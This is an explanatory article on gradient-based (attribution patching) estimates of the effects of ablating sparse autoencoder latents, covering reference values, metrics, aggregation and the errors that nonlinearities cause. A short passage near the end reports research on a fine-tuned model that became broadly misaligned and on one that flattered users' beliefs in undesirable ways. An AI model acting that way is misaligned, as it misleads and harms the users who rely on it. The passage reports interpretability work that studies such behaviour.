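# Gradient-based estimates of what ablating a sparse autoencoder latent does, and how accurate they are

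## What it means to ablate one dictionary latent

A language model predicts the next token by passing vectors of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. These vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries at every token position, and people can rarely say what a single entry means. Researchers therefore train small auxiliary networks, sparse autoencoders (SAEs, also called dictionaries), to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of more readable units, or latents. Some latents respond to plural nouns, some respond to words about nursing, and others are hard to describe.

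A latent that responds to plural nouns may not affect the model's choice of verb. To test whether it does, a researcher can ablate the latent by overwriting its value, then rerun the rest of the model and record how the output changes. This gives the exact effect but requires a separate run for each latent. With gradients, one extra computation gives an estimate of each latent's effect. Judging the accuracy of these estimates requires a precise definition of the effect they approximate.

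### Latents, decoder directions and the error term

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

The decoder direction of latent $i$, $v_i$, is a fixed unit vector with as many entries as $x$. The latent activation $f_i(x)$ is the weight of that direction in the sum. An encoder computes these weights from $x$, and its last step, the selection rule, sets most of them to zero. The offset $b$ is the same for every input. The SAE error term $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the other terms miss. The SAEs in that paper were trained on activations from Pythia-70M, a small open model, and have 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. In the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, only about 50 to 110 latents are active at an average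 position.

The error term accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance of the activations in Pythia-70M. For public SAEs on the larger Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured an unexplained share of 6% at the first layer and 53% at the worst layer. A model that ran on the reconstruction alone would therefore behave differently even with no latent ablated. To avoid this, Li and Subramani compute the error term on the unmodified prompt, add it back and hold it constant, so that the model with its SAEs inserted gives the same output as the original. If the code instead recomputed the error after the ablation, as the gap between the old $x$ and the altered sum, the error term would add back exactly what the ablation had removed, and the model's output would not change.

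With the error fixed, ablating latent $i$ comes down to one addition,

$$x \;\rightarrow\; x + (r_i - f_i)\,v_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the reference value, the number that replaces the latent activation. If the activation is 4 and the reference value is 0, the ablation subtracts four times the decoder direction. The other latents at that site keep their values, and all later layers compute from the altered vector.

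### The true effect

The output of a language model is a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens. A researcher reduces it to one number, the metric $m$. The true effect of a latent is the change in that number:

$$T_i = m(\text{prompt} \mid f_i = r_i) - m(\text{prompt}).$$

Marks and colleagues use the term "indirect effect" for this quantity, after its name in causal mediation analysis.

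Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Setting one latent to zero at every position but the first raises the probability to 0.403, a true effect of about +0.14 in log-probability. The positive sign means that the latent had been lowering the probability of "Turkish". Setting another latent to zero barely changes the probability, although this edit changes the activations four times as much, measured by its norm. A latent's activation strength is thus a poor guide to its effect, which also depends on how later layers respond to the latent's direction. Guo and colleagues picked the example after their main analysis, under a rule that required such a contrast, so it doesn't show how often such contrasts occur.

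Ablating "one latent" can mean overwriting it at every position in the prompt or at a single position. Guo and colleagues overwrite a latent at all positions at once. When their prompts follow a template, Marks and colleagues treat the same latent at different positions as separate nodes, each with its own effect. On free text, they sum the effects over positions. This sum need not equal the effect of overwriting the latent at all positions together, because later layers can combine the changes nonlinearly.

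The other convention is that everything else stays intact. If either of two latents is enough to produce an answer, ablating only one leaves the answer unchanged, so each has a true effect of zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe this as an OR gate and connect it with backup behaviour, in which later parts of a model partly make up for a missing one. They cite a measurement in which later parts made up for about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so the ablation showed only the remaining 0.3. That figure is for components larger than latents. Still, even an estimate that matched the true effect perfectly would not reveal this kind of redundancy.

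### The choice of reference value

The simplest reference value is zero, which removes the latent's contribution entirely. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, repeat a common complaint that zero is arbitrary and can push a model far from any state it normally reaches. This is a bigger concern for an attention head, whose output is hardly ever zero, than for a latent, which the selection rule already sets to zero at most positions. But setting the Turkey latent to zero in a text about Turkey may still create a combination of activations that no real prompt produces.

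Mean ablation replaces the latent's activation with its average over some set of prompts. Miller and colleagues describe this as deleting the information that varies across the set and preserving what is constant. Suppose a latent has the value 5 in every sentence of a test set on verb agreement. Mean ablation over that set leaves it at 5, while zero ablation removes it. A sparse latent that is active at one position in a hundred, with a value of 10, has a mean of 0.1. Setting it to its mean is nearly a zero ablation at the position where it is active, but also raises it from 0 to 0.1 at the other ninety-nine. Under Guo and colleagues' formal definition, too, mean ablation changes positions where the latent was inactive, whereas zero ablation does not.

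A third option is to take the replacement value from a contrasting prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Rerunning it with activations from "The Louvre is in" reveals which parts of the model process the landmark, while using activations from an Italian version of the sentence reveals where the model stores the prompt's language. This method can't detect the effect of anything the two prompts share. For example, a latent for political leaders has the same value on "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", so the true effect of swapping its value is exactly zero, even if setting it to zero would make the answer much worse. Some researchers take replacements from many other prompts in turn and average the effects. Mean ablation instead inserts one average activation and measures a single effect, as McGrath and colleagues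 (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*.

Marks and colleagues use all three reference values in one paper. They use contrast values for pairs of prompts, zero for single texts, and means to test whether a finished circuit accounts for a behaviour. Effects are not comparable across these experiments. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, notes that researchers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution implicit, though the outcome depends on them.

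### The choice of metric

For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", Marks and colleagues take the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". This difference isolates the choice between singular and plural. If an ablation makes both verbs twice as likely, the difference doesn't change, but the log-probability of "are" alone rises by 0.69. Both metrics are valid, but they measure different effects, so a latent that promotes verbs in general will look irrelevant by the difference even though ablating it substantially changes the log-probability of "are".

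Plain probability is a less convenient metric because it flattens out near 0 and 1. If an ablation lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 2, a probability of 0.5 falls to 0.12, but a probability of 0.999 falls only to 0.993. Accuracy, the share of prompts that the model gets right, is even less suitable for gradient-based estimates because it changes only when the top answer changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Li and Subramani therefore compute their gradients on the log-probability of the correct answer and use accuracy only when they ablate the units they have selected.

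### What a gradient is, and why one backward pass covers all latents

A gradient is a collection of slopes. If raising a latent's activation by 0.01 raises the metric by 0.002, the slope of the metric with respect to that latent is 0.2. Measuring each slope by nudging the latent and rerunning the model would take as much compute as ablating the latent.

Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train neural networks, avoids the reruns. A model is a long chain of simple operations, and calculus gives the slope of each. The algorithm starts at the metric, computes its slopes with respect to the inputs of the last operation, and uses these to compute the slopes one operation further back, until it reaches the first layer. It computes the slopes at layer 20 once and reuses them for everything that feeds into layer 20. One such sweep, called a backward pass, takes a small multiple of the compute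 of an ordinary forward run and yields the gradient $\nabla_x m$ at every layer and position.

From there the latents are cheap. Raising $f_i$ by a small amount $\delta$ moves $x$ by $\delta v_i$, and so

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} = \nabla_x m \cdot v_i.$$

In Gemma-2-2B, $\nabla_x m$ has 2,304 entries at each layer and position. Computing the slope of $m$ with respect to a latent's activation takes one dot product with this vector and no further run of the model. Attribution patching, the simplest of the gradient estimates, multiplies this slope by $r_i - f_i$, the change that the ablation makes to the activation. But the slope describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, and the change made by an ablation can be large.

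### The cost of the exact answer

The number of latents in Li and Subramani's setup shows why researchers accept an approximation. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, includes an SAE of width 16k for the residual stream after each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, for a total of 425,984 latents. The model has only 234 attention heads and MLP blocks (an MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each position separately), few enough to ablate one by one.

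A contrasting prompt shortens the list, because a latent with the same value on both prompts has no effect to measure. About 10,700 to 31,100 latents per example remain, and each needs its own forward pass. Li and Subramani use a thousand examples per task, which makes roughly 11 to 31 million passes. At an assumed hundred passes per second, these would take 30 to 86 hours for one task and one model, and longer to measure a separate effect at each token position. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many latents there are. The gap grows with wider dictionaries, and the 65k versions of the same SAEs hold 1.7 million latents.

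### Ways of being right or wrong

An estimate can match the true effect in one respect but not in another. The crudest test is whether it has the same sign as the true effect, meaning it predicts whether the metric rises or falls. Guo and colleagues measure sign agreement only over ablations that changed the metric, and they count an estimate of zero as a miss.

Matching the size of the true effect is a stricter test of an estimate. The relative error divides the gap between the estimated and true effects by the true effect, so it is unstable for latents whose true effect is near zero. The mean absolute error avoids this problem, but a few latents with large effects can dominate it.

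Researchers often only need to know which latents have the largest absolute effects. Recall measures this more directly than rank correlation does. It is the share of the $k$ latents with the largest true effects that the estimate also places in its top $k$. Rank correlation compares the whole ordering by absolute effect, so when there are thousands of latents and most have effects near zero, it mainly reflects the order of latents that researchers will not examine.

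Four invented latents show how far these measures can diverge.

| Latent | True effect | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.20 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| B | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| C | +0.45 | +0.15 | +0.45 |
| D | −0.24 | −0.08 | −0.24 |

Estimate 1 gets every sign and the full ranking right, so its recall is perfect for any $k$, but every value is too small by a factor of three. This doesn't matter to a researcher who wants to inspect the two most influential latents by hand, but it does if she applies a fixed cut-off. Marks and colleagues keep latents whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, which is 0.2 in one of their circuits. At that threshold, using the true effects would keep all four latents, while using Estimate 1 would keep only A and B. The ranking is preserved only because the factor is the same for all four latents. If the estimate had shrunk only A, to −0.40,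 A would have dropped to third place behind B and C.

Estimate 2 is exact for three of the four latents but misses the largest effect entirely. Its median relative error is zero, and its mean absolute error is 0.30, compared with 0.44 for Estimate 1. Estimate 2 is better by both measures, but a researcher who relied on it would discard the latent with the largest effect.

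## Estimating every latent's effect from one backward pass

Suppose a researcher varies the activation of one latent on a fixed prompt and leaves everything else at that site alone. The metric becomes a function of a single number. Write $h(t)$ for the metric when latent $i$ has activation $t$. The unmodified model sits at $t = f_i$, the ablation moves it to $t = r_i$, and the true effect is $h(r_i) - h(f_i)$. A Taylor expansion around the original activation gives

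$$h(r_i) - h(f_i) = h'(f_i)\,(r_i - f_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}h''(f_i)\,(r_i - f_i)^2 + \dots$$

The one-pass estimate keeps the first term and drops the rest, which is where its errors come from:

$$\hat{T}_i = (r_i - f_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} = (r_i - f_i)\,(\nabla_x m \cdot v_i).$$

The second form writes the slope as the dot product from the previous section, which contains the latent's decoder direction but nothing from the encoder. The encoder computes $f_i$ from $x$, and an ablation then overwrites $f_i$. The later layers receive only the altered activation vector, so the encoder matters only because it sets $f_i$, and therefore the size of the edit. This is convenient for SAEs whose selection rule has a jump, such as JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold and the full value above it. Guo and colleagues point out that such a discontinuity affects the size of the edit but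 not the gradient.

Suppose a model's activation vectors have two entries. A latent has activation 4 and decoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the model's gradient at that layer is $(0.5, -0.25)$. The latent's slope is $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.1$. Zero ablation changes the activation by $-4$, so the estimate is $-0.4$. Setting the activation to a reference value of 1 instead changes it by $-3$, so the estimate is $-0.3$. Only the last multiplication differs, so a researcher who has saved the slopes can switch reference values without running the backward pass again.

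The estimates for all latents at one site, plus one for the SAE error term, sum exactly to the estimate for replacing the whole activation vector. If $x'$ is the activation vector on a contrasting prompt, then $x' - x$ is the sum of the latents' changes $(r_i - f_i)\,v_i$ and the change in the error term, and taking the dot product with $\nabla_x m$ preserves that sum. True effects need not add up, since two redundant latents can each have a true effect of zero even though replacing both changes $m$. The estimates also don't add up across layers, because a latent at layer 5 may act on the output through a latent at layer 10, and adding the two would count that contribution twice.

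### Where the method comes from

The formula was in use before anyone applied it to latents. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a project from February and March 2022 at Anthropic, and credits his colleague Chris Olah with suggesting gradient-based approximations. Nanda wanted to know which attention heads and neurons matter without rerunning the model for each one. He estimated that patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take about 30,000 times as much compute as the gradient-based estimate. He presented the method as a way of generating hypotheses for stricter tests, and mentioned in passing that it could be applied to directions in an overcomplete basis if somebody found a good one. SAE decoder directions form such a basis.

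In March 2024, Marks and colleagues applied the formula to latents throughout a model. Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Andy Jones applied it to a single layer that same month, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of notes that its writers compare to remarks at a lab meeting. They scored the latents at the word "Jordan" in "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One latent scored clearly highest, and it responds to words such as "layup" and "point guard".

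The sign convention varies. Anthropic multiplies the activation by the slope to get the latent's contribution to the metric, which is $+0.4$ in the example above. The estimated effect of zero ablation is $-0.4$ because ablation removes that contribution. The sign flips again if the metric is the model's loss, the negative log-probability of the correct text.

### Getting the slopes out of a real model

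Backpropagation only computes gradients for quantities used in the model's computation, and an ordinary language model doesn't use SAE latents. Marks and colleagues therefore insert the SAE into the forward pass. At each site they compute the latent activations $f_i$ and the error term $\epsilon$ from $x$, then replace $x$ with the sum $\sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon$. This sum equals $x$, so the model's output doesn't change, but backpropagation can now compute gradients for the latents.

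Computing the slopes correctly requires a stop-gradient on the error term $\epsilon$, which makes the backward pass treat $\epsilon$ as a constant. A straightforward implementation without it gives a slope of zero for every latent. The program computes $\epsilon = x - \hat{x}$, where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction, so $\epsilon$ also depends on the latents. Raising $f_i$ by 0.01 adds $0.01\,v_i$ to the reconstruction and subtracts $0.01\,v_i$ from the error, so their sum doesn't change. The same cancellation undoes an exact ablation when the code recomputes the error afterwards. With the stop-gradient, the slope for latent $i$ is $\nabla_x m \cdot v_i$.

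This repair distorts the gradients at earlier layers. With $\epsilon$ constant, the gradient can get from the sum back to the original $x$ only through the SAE's encoder, so the backward pass loses whatever the SAE fails to capture. In the two-entry example, suppose the latent is the only active one and its encoder reads $x$ along the same direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$. The gradient arriving from above is $(0.5, -0.25)$, but the gradient passed to earlier layers is the slope 0.1 times the encoder direction, or $(0.06, 0.08)$. The first entry has shrunk to about an eighth of its size and the second has changed sign. The estimate for every latent at an earlier layer would use this distorted gradient.

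Marks and colleagues correct the distortion with a pass-through gradient. During the backward pass, they replace the gradient at the SAE's input with the gradient at its output, so earlier layers receive exactly the gradient of the original model. Without this step, the gradient from the output to an earlier latent would pass through the encoders of later SAEs, including their jumps.

Marks and colleagues describe a simpler method but don't use it. The researcher runs the original model with no SAE in it and saves $x$ and $\nabla_x m$ at each site. Afterwards, they encode $x$ to get the latent activations and multiply $\nabla_x m$ by the matrix of decoder directions to get the slopes. The slope for the error term is $\nabla_x m$ itself. No gradient passes through an SAE, so none can cancel or take a wrong path there. Inserting the SAEs is still useful when the researcher also wants gradients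 from one latent to another, or plans to run exact ablations with the same code. The two methods should agree up to rounding on the same prompt, so one is an easy check on the other.

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) drops the encoder. For SAEs with about two million latents, it replaces $f_i$ with the projection $x \cdot v_i$, the component of the activation vector along the decoder direction. This is easier to compute, but the score then estimates the effect of resetting a direction in the activation vector, whichever latents contributed to it. Suppose the only active latent contributes $4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2)$ to $x$. An inactive latent with direction $(1, 0)$ then has a projection of 2.4, so it can receive a sizeable score even though ablating it to zero would do nothing.

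### Choosing the reference value, the run and the metric

The formula accepts any reference value, but the choice determines which latents can get a nonzero estimate. With a reference value of zero, an inactive latent has $r_i - f_i = 0$, so its estimated effect is zero, which is exactly right, and only the active latents need a dot product. Zero ablation also needs no second prompt, so it works on any text with one forward and one backward pass. However, the ranking then includes latents with general functions, such as marking the text as English. Taking the reference values from a contrasting prompt cancels out these latents and usually makes the edit smaller, which suits a linear approximation. It also gives estimates to latents that are active only on the contrasting prompt. Mean ablation gives estimates to almost every latent, but most of the edits are tiny.

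When the estimate uses a pair of prompts, the gradient has to come from the run that the researcher imagines editing. Marks and colleagues edit the original prompt, so they take the gradient there. In his main example, Nanda instead takes the gradient on a corrupted prompt and estimates how far each activation from the clean prompt would restore the right answer. The formula is the same with the runs swapped, but it approximates a different quantity. If two latents are redundant, inserting one into the corrupted run restores the answer, while removing one from the clean run has no effect. If the answer needs both latents, inserting one has no effect, while removing one loses the answer. Nanda adds that the gradient should come from a sensible run, but the inserted values can be arbitrary, including zeros and averages.

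The estimate can depend a good deal on where the gradient is taken. Suppose the slope is 0.1 at the original activation of 4 and 0.3 at zero, and changes evenly in between. The first slope gives an estimate of $-0.4$ and the second $-1.2$. The true effect is $-0.8$, which the midpoint slope of 0.2 gives exactly. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares gradients at the midpoint and the starting point for patching whole activation vectors. Midpoint gradients come close to the true effect at the model's readout. On mirrored sets of prompts, starting-point gradients have, to leading order, twice the error of midpoint gradients, with the opposite sign. The factor of two matches a textbook result in numerical integration, where averaging the slopes at both ends of an interval has twice the error of using the slope in the middle. The paper's result is for whole vectors, not single latents, and a midpoint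 gradient requires a run with activations that neither prompt produces. The one-pass estimate uses the gradient at the original activations because that gradient can be used for every latent and every reference value.

The metric affects the gradient because the backward pass starts from it. A model assigns each token a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. If the answer has probability $p$, the slope of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$. This slope is 0.5 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.001 when $p = 0.999$, so any latent that works by raising this logit appears to have almost no effect on a confident prediction. The difference between the answer's logit and another token's logit has a slope of 1 in both cases. It also equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because the conversion subtracts the same amount from both logits. This is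 a good reason to follow Nanda's advice and use the logit difference when a task has two candidate answers, and the log-probability when it has no natural wrong answer.

Nanda warns against using plain probability as the metric, because it can hide a large change in log-probability. This matters less for a gradient estimate on a single prompt. Since $\partial p / \partial f_i = p \cdot \partial \log p / \partial f_i$, switching from log-probability to probability multiplies every latent's estimate by the same number, $p$, and leaves the ranking unchanged. The choice matters more when averaging over prompts, because a prompt with $p = 0.9$ then gets ninety times the weight of one with $p = 0.01$.

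The wrong answer in a logit difference should also be chosen carefully. Nanda describes a poor pairing, "Paris" against "Rome" for prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. He suspects that GPT-2 looks up the two landmarks at different token positions. If so, a patch at one position brings in information about Paris, a patch at the other destroys information about Rome, and both patches raise the logit difference.

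Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens needs a metric for whole completions. Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample two completions of the same prompt from the same model, one with the undesirable behaviour and one without. They compute each latent's attribution score on each completion, with the loss as the metric, and subtract one score from the other. Because the prompt's activations are the same in both cases, this is equivalent to a single estimate whose metric is the difference between the two losses. That metric extends the logit difference from single tokens to whole completions. They prefer completions that the model wrote itself because the score is meant to explain what caused the behaviour, and the model might never have produced a completion taken from elsewhere.

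### Averaging over positions and prompts

One backward pass yields an estimate for each latent at each token position of one prompt. To describe a behaviour, a researcher has to combine these estimates over positions and then over prompts. Marks and colleagues keep positions separate for templated prompts and sum over them for free text, then average over prompts in both cases. The sum of the estimates at each position equals the first-order estimate of overwriting the latent at every position at once, whereas the true effects of the separate edits need not add up to the true effect of the joint edit. Dupre la Tour and Mossing take the mean over the prompt's tokens instead of the sum, so a latent that fires once gets less weight in a long prompt than in a short one.

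Both groups average the signed estimates, so a latent with estimates of $+0.4$ on one prompt and $-0.4$ on another scores zero. This works for finding latents that push the behaviour in a consistent direction, and it lets accidental features of single prompts cancel. But it is the wrong way to test whether the model uses a latent, because a latent that detects plural subjects may well raise the metric on half the prompts and lower it on the other half. Averaging absolute values keeps that latent, but noise then accumulates too, and latents that fire often rise in the ranking. Marks and colleagues take the absolute value only when they compare the average to their threshold, so they keep latents that consistently work against the correct answer.

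The order of multiplying and averaging also matters. It's tempting to store each latent's average activation and average slope over a dataset and multiply the two, since this takes little memory. Write $\Delta = r - f$ for the change to the latent, $s$ for its slope, and a bar for the average over prompts. Then

$$\overline{\Delta s} = \bar{\Delta}\,\bar{s} + \overline{(\Delta - \bar{\Delta})(s - \bar{s})}.$$

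The left side is the average estimate. Multiplying the average edit by the average slope omits the last term, which is the covariance between the two. For example, a latent might have activation 4 and slope 0.1 on one prompt, and activation 0 and slope $-0.5$ on another. For zero ablation, the two estimates are $-0.4$ and 0, which average $-0.2$. The average edit is $-2$ and the average slope is $-0.2$, so their product is $+0.4$, which has the wrong sign because it omits the covariance of $-0.6$.

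Guo and colleagues call this term the edit-gradient covariance. It vanishes for steering, because steering adds the same vector to the activations on every prompt and a constant edit can't covary with anything. It does not vanish for ablation, where the edit depends on how strongly the latent fires. They name rarely firing latents as the typical case. Such a latent has a slope on every prompt, and the slopes from the many prompts where there is nothing to ablate dominate the average. Replacing zero with a fixed mean doesn't change the covariance. In the example, a reference value of 1 turns the edits into $-3$ and $+1$, the average estimate into $-0.4$ and the product of averages into $+0.2$, so the covariance is still $-0.6$. The safe procedure is to multiply the edit by the slope at each position of each prompt before averaging.

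### Ranking by activation alone

Many researchers still look for important latents by listing those that fire most strongly. For zero ablation, the one-pass estimate is the activation times the slope, up to sign, so this list ignores the slope. Suppose the earlier model with gradient $(0.5, -0.25)$ has three latents. The first has activation 4 and slope 0.1. The second has activation 1 and direction $(1, 0)$, which gives it a slope of 0.5. The third is inactive, but its direction lines up with the gradient, which gives it the largest possible slope, 0.56. The first latent ranks highest by activation and the third by slope, but the second has the largest estimated effect, since the estimates are $-0.4$, $-0.5$ and 0. According to Dupre la Tour and Mossing, the gradient finds latents that could bring about a completion, which is useful for steering, while the product of activation and slope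 finds those that did bring it about.

An experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, published in 2024 on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, shows how far rankings by attribution and by activation can diverge. The prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", and the metric was the logit of "Sacramento" minus that of "Albany". The researchers ablated every active latent to get the true ranking. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active latents. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects but was only the 70th most active, and the one for California was 97th. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts attribution and ablation found mostly latents tied to the input words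 or the output.

The pattern holds beyond one prompt. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports that many active latents make no difference to performance when ablated.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared selecting latents by attribution with selecting them by activation difference, using a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. From 35 pairs of completions, they selected the hundred latents with the largest difference in attribution, and compared them with the hundred whose activations differed most between this model and an aligned one. More latents in the first set could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average influence was larger. A second test, on a model that validated users' beliefs in undesirable ways, gave the same result. These results favour attribution, but the two methods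 also differ in that one contrasts completions and the other contrasts models. Steering is also a different intervention from ablation. Guo and colleagues measured ablation effects directly. On held-out prompts, the sets of latents they chose by attribution had larger average ablation effects, in absolute value, than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or the coefficients of a linear probe.

They also prove that better statistics on activations would not close the gap in general. Data from a set of prompts can show how the output responds only along directions in which the activations vary between prompts. Adding an extra linear response to the model along a direction that never varies would leave every activation and output on those prompts unchanged, and therefore every correlation between them. But an intervention that moves activations along that direction could then have an effect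 of any size and either sign. In their evaluation, which used at most eleven prompts per group, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the activations varied. A gradient also measures the response in directions with no variation, because it is calculated from the model's computation rather than from recorded activations and outputs.

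## Why the estimate departs from the true effect

As a latent's activation moves from $f_i$ to its reference value $r_i$, the metric follows some curve $h$. The true effect is the change in activation times the average slope of that curve:

$$h(r_i) - h(f_i) = (r_i - f_i) \times \big(\text{average of } h'(t) \text{ for } t \text{ between } f_i \text{ and } r_i\big).$$

The one-pass estimate uses the slope at the starting point, $h'(f_i)$, instead of the average slope along the path. The estimate is too large if the curve is steeper at the start than along the rest of the path, and too small if it is flatter there. If the starting slope and the average slope have opposite signs, the estimate has the wrong sign. Integrated gradients address this error by averaging slopes from several points on the path, but this requires more passes through the model.

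### Strongly active latents

When the slope changes slowly, most of the error comes from the first Taylor term that the estimate drops, $\tfrac{1}{2}h''(f_i)(r_i - f_i)^2$. The estimate grows in proportion to the change in activation, while the dropped term grows with the square of that change. Suppose the slope is 0.1 and the second derivative is 0.02 at the latent's activation, all higher terms are zero, and the ablation sets the latent to zero. For an activation of 1, the estimate is $-0.1$ and the dropped term is $+0.01$. For an activation of 5, they are $-0.5$ and $+0.25$. For an activation of 10, they are $-1$ and $+1$, which cancel, so the ablation has no effect even though the estimate may rank the latent near the top.

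Taking the reference value from a contrasting prompt often reduces this risk. If the activation moves from 5 to 4 on the same curve, the estimate drops a term of only 0.01. Overwriting a latent at many positions increases the risk. If a latent fires equally at five positions, and a later layer adds the five signals before applying a nonlinear function, the combined change is five times as large as at one position and the dropped term is 25 times as large.

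The effective size of a change depends on the rest of the activation vector, because later layers rescale the vector to a standard length before using it. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that the estimate was close to exact patching for the outputs of attention heads and of nearly all layers. It was inaccurate for whole residual-stream vectors and for the output of the first MLP block, which he attributes partly to their size relative to the rest of the stream. A single latent among dozens of active ones is usually a small part of the vector, which helps make the estimate accurate.

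Guo and colleagues used steering to measure how large a change the linear prediction holds for. They added a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activations, subtracted the same multiple in a second run, and compared the difference between the two outcomes with the gradient's prediction. When the multiple matched the latent's maximum observed activation, the prediction had the right sign in nearly every case. At five times that size, the measured response differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted value in most cases. Zero ablation at one position never changes a latent by more than its maximum, so it stays within the range where the predicted sign was nearly always right. However, the test is lenient, because comparing changes in opposite directions cancels the squared term, which remains when an ablation changes the latent in only one direction.

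### Saturation and thresholds

The dropped term describes the error well only while the curve bends gently. Some curves in a neural network go flat, and then the estimate can miss almost the whole effect. For example, tanh is steep near zero and levels off towards 1. ReLU returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so $\text{ReLU}(f-2)$ stays at zero until the activation passes 2. The table compares the effect of zero ablation with its estimate for these functions and for a curve that rises and then falls.

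| Metric $m(f)$ | Activation | Slope there | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tanh(f)$ | 0.3 | 0.915 | −0.291 | −0.275 |
| $\tanh(f)$ | 3 | 0.010 | −0.995 | −0.030 |
| $\text{ReLU}(f-2)$ | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| $3f - f^2$ | 2 | −1 | −2 | +2 |

At an activation of 3, the tanh latent accounts for almost the entire metric, yet its estimate is about the same as at an activation of 0.03. The estimate's magnitude peaks at about 0.45, at an activation of 0.77, then shrinks while the true effect keeps growing. Adding the squared term at $f = 3$ only moves the estimate to $-0.12$, because the second derivative is small there too.

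The ReLU example has the opposite problem. Ablation lowers the metric only until the activation reaches 2, but the estimate extends the initial slope to an activation of zero. The exaggeration is proportionally larger when the activation starts closer to the threshold. At an activation of 2.1, the true effect is $-0.1$ and the estimate is $-2.1$. With the same function, the estimate can also miss an effect. If an activation of 1 is replaced with a reference value of 3 from a contrasting prompt, the metric rises by 1, but the estimate is zero.

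Overestimates usually do less harm than misses, because a researcher who ablates the shortlisted latents exactly will notice that one of them does little, but has no reason to look at a latent whose estimate is near zero. For this reason, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of attribution patching for attention heads and neurons, concentrates on misses.

### Where these curves occur in a transformer

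**Attention weights.** An attention head scores each earlier position against the current one, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head then adds up information from those positions in proportion to their weights. If only one score changes, its weight follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat where the weight is near 0 or 1. The slope at weight $a$ is $a(1-a)$.

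Suppose an ablation lowers the attention score of a position with weight 0.99 by 6. The weight falls by 0.79, to 0.20, but the initial slope predicts a fall of only 0.06. If the weight had started at 0.5, it would have fallen by just under 0.5, while the slope predicts a fall of 1.5, which would make the weight negative. Nanda expects the estimate to work for shifts in the middle of the range, such as from 0.3 to 0.7. For that shift, the initial slope predicts a rise of 0.36 instead of 0.40.

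A head can be saturated even when no single weight is close to 1. Suppose two positions carry the same information and each has a weight of 0.495. If an ablation lowers both scores by 6, their combined weight falls from 0.99 to 0.20, but the gradient again predicts a fall of only 0.06. Lowering one score alone would mostly move weight to the other position, so the gradient with respect to each score is small. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this kind of redistribution "attention self-repair" and reports that it makes gradients vanish for influential attention scores.

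Errors in approximating the softmax distort the estimate more when more of the effect passes through changes in attention. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, freezing the attention weights preserved 0.90 of the effect of swapping whole activation vectors, so these errors would have affected only a small part of it. Single latents may behave differently, especially those that help a head attend to the right position.

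Attention also multiplies its weights by the information at each position. If a latent affects both factors, the gradient estimate adds the effects of changing each factor alone and omits the product of the two changes. In the simplest case, both factors equal the latent's activation $f$, and the metric is their product, $f^2$. Ablating the latent when $f = 1$ changes the metric by $-1$, but the estimate is $-2$.

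**MLP neurons.** Each MLP neuron applies an activation function, such as ReLU or its smooth relative GELU, to a weighted sum of its inputs. The gradient overestimates the effect of ablation, as in the table, when the latent pushes a neuron over its threshold, and misses the effect when the latent holds the neuron below it. For example, a ReLU neuron with input $1-f$, where $f$ is the latent's activation, has zero output and zero slope at $f = 3$. The estimate is therefore 0, but zero ablation raises the output to 1. With GELU, the estimate can even have the wrong sign, because the function dips slightly for moderately negative inputs. In the same example, the true change is $+0.89$ and the estimate is $-0.26$.

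**Normalization.** Before each attention or MLP block, the model divides the activation vector by a measure of its size, so ablating one latent changes the scale of all the others. Suppose the vector is $(3, 4)$ and normalization divides it by its length, 5, to give $(0.6, 0.8)$. If a latent contributes $(3, 0)$, ablating it leaves $(0, 4)$, which normalizes to $(0, 1)$. The first entry falls by 0.6, and the second rises by 0.2 even though the latent contributed nothing to it. The gradient estimate gives changes of $-0.38$ and $+0.29$.

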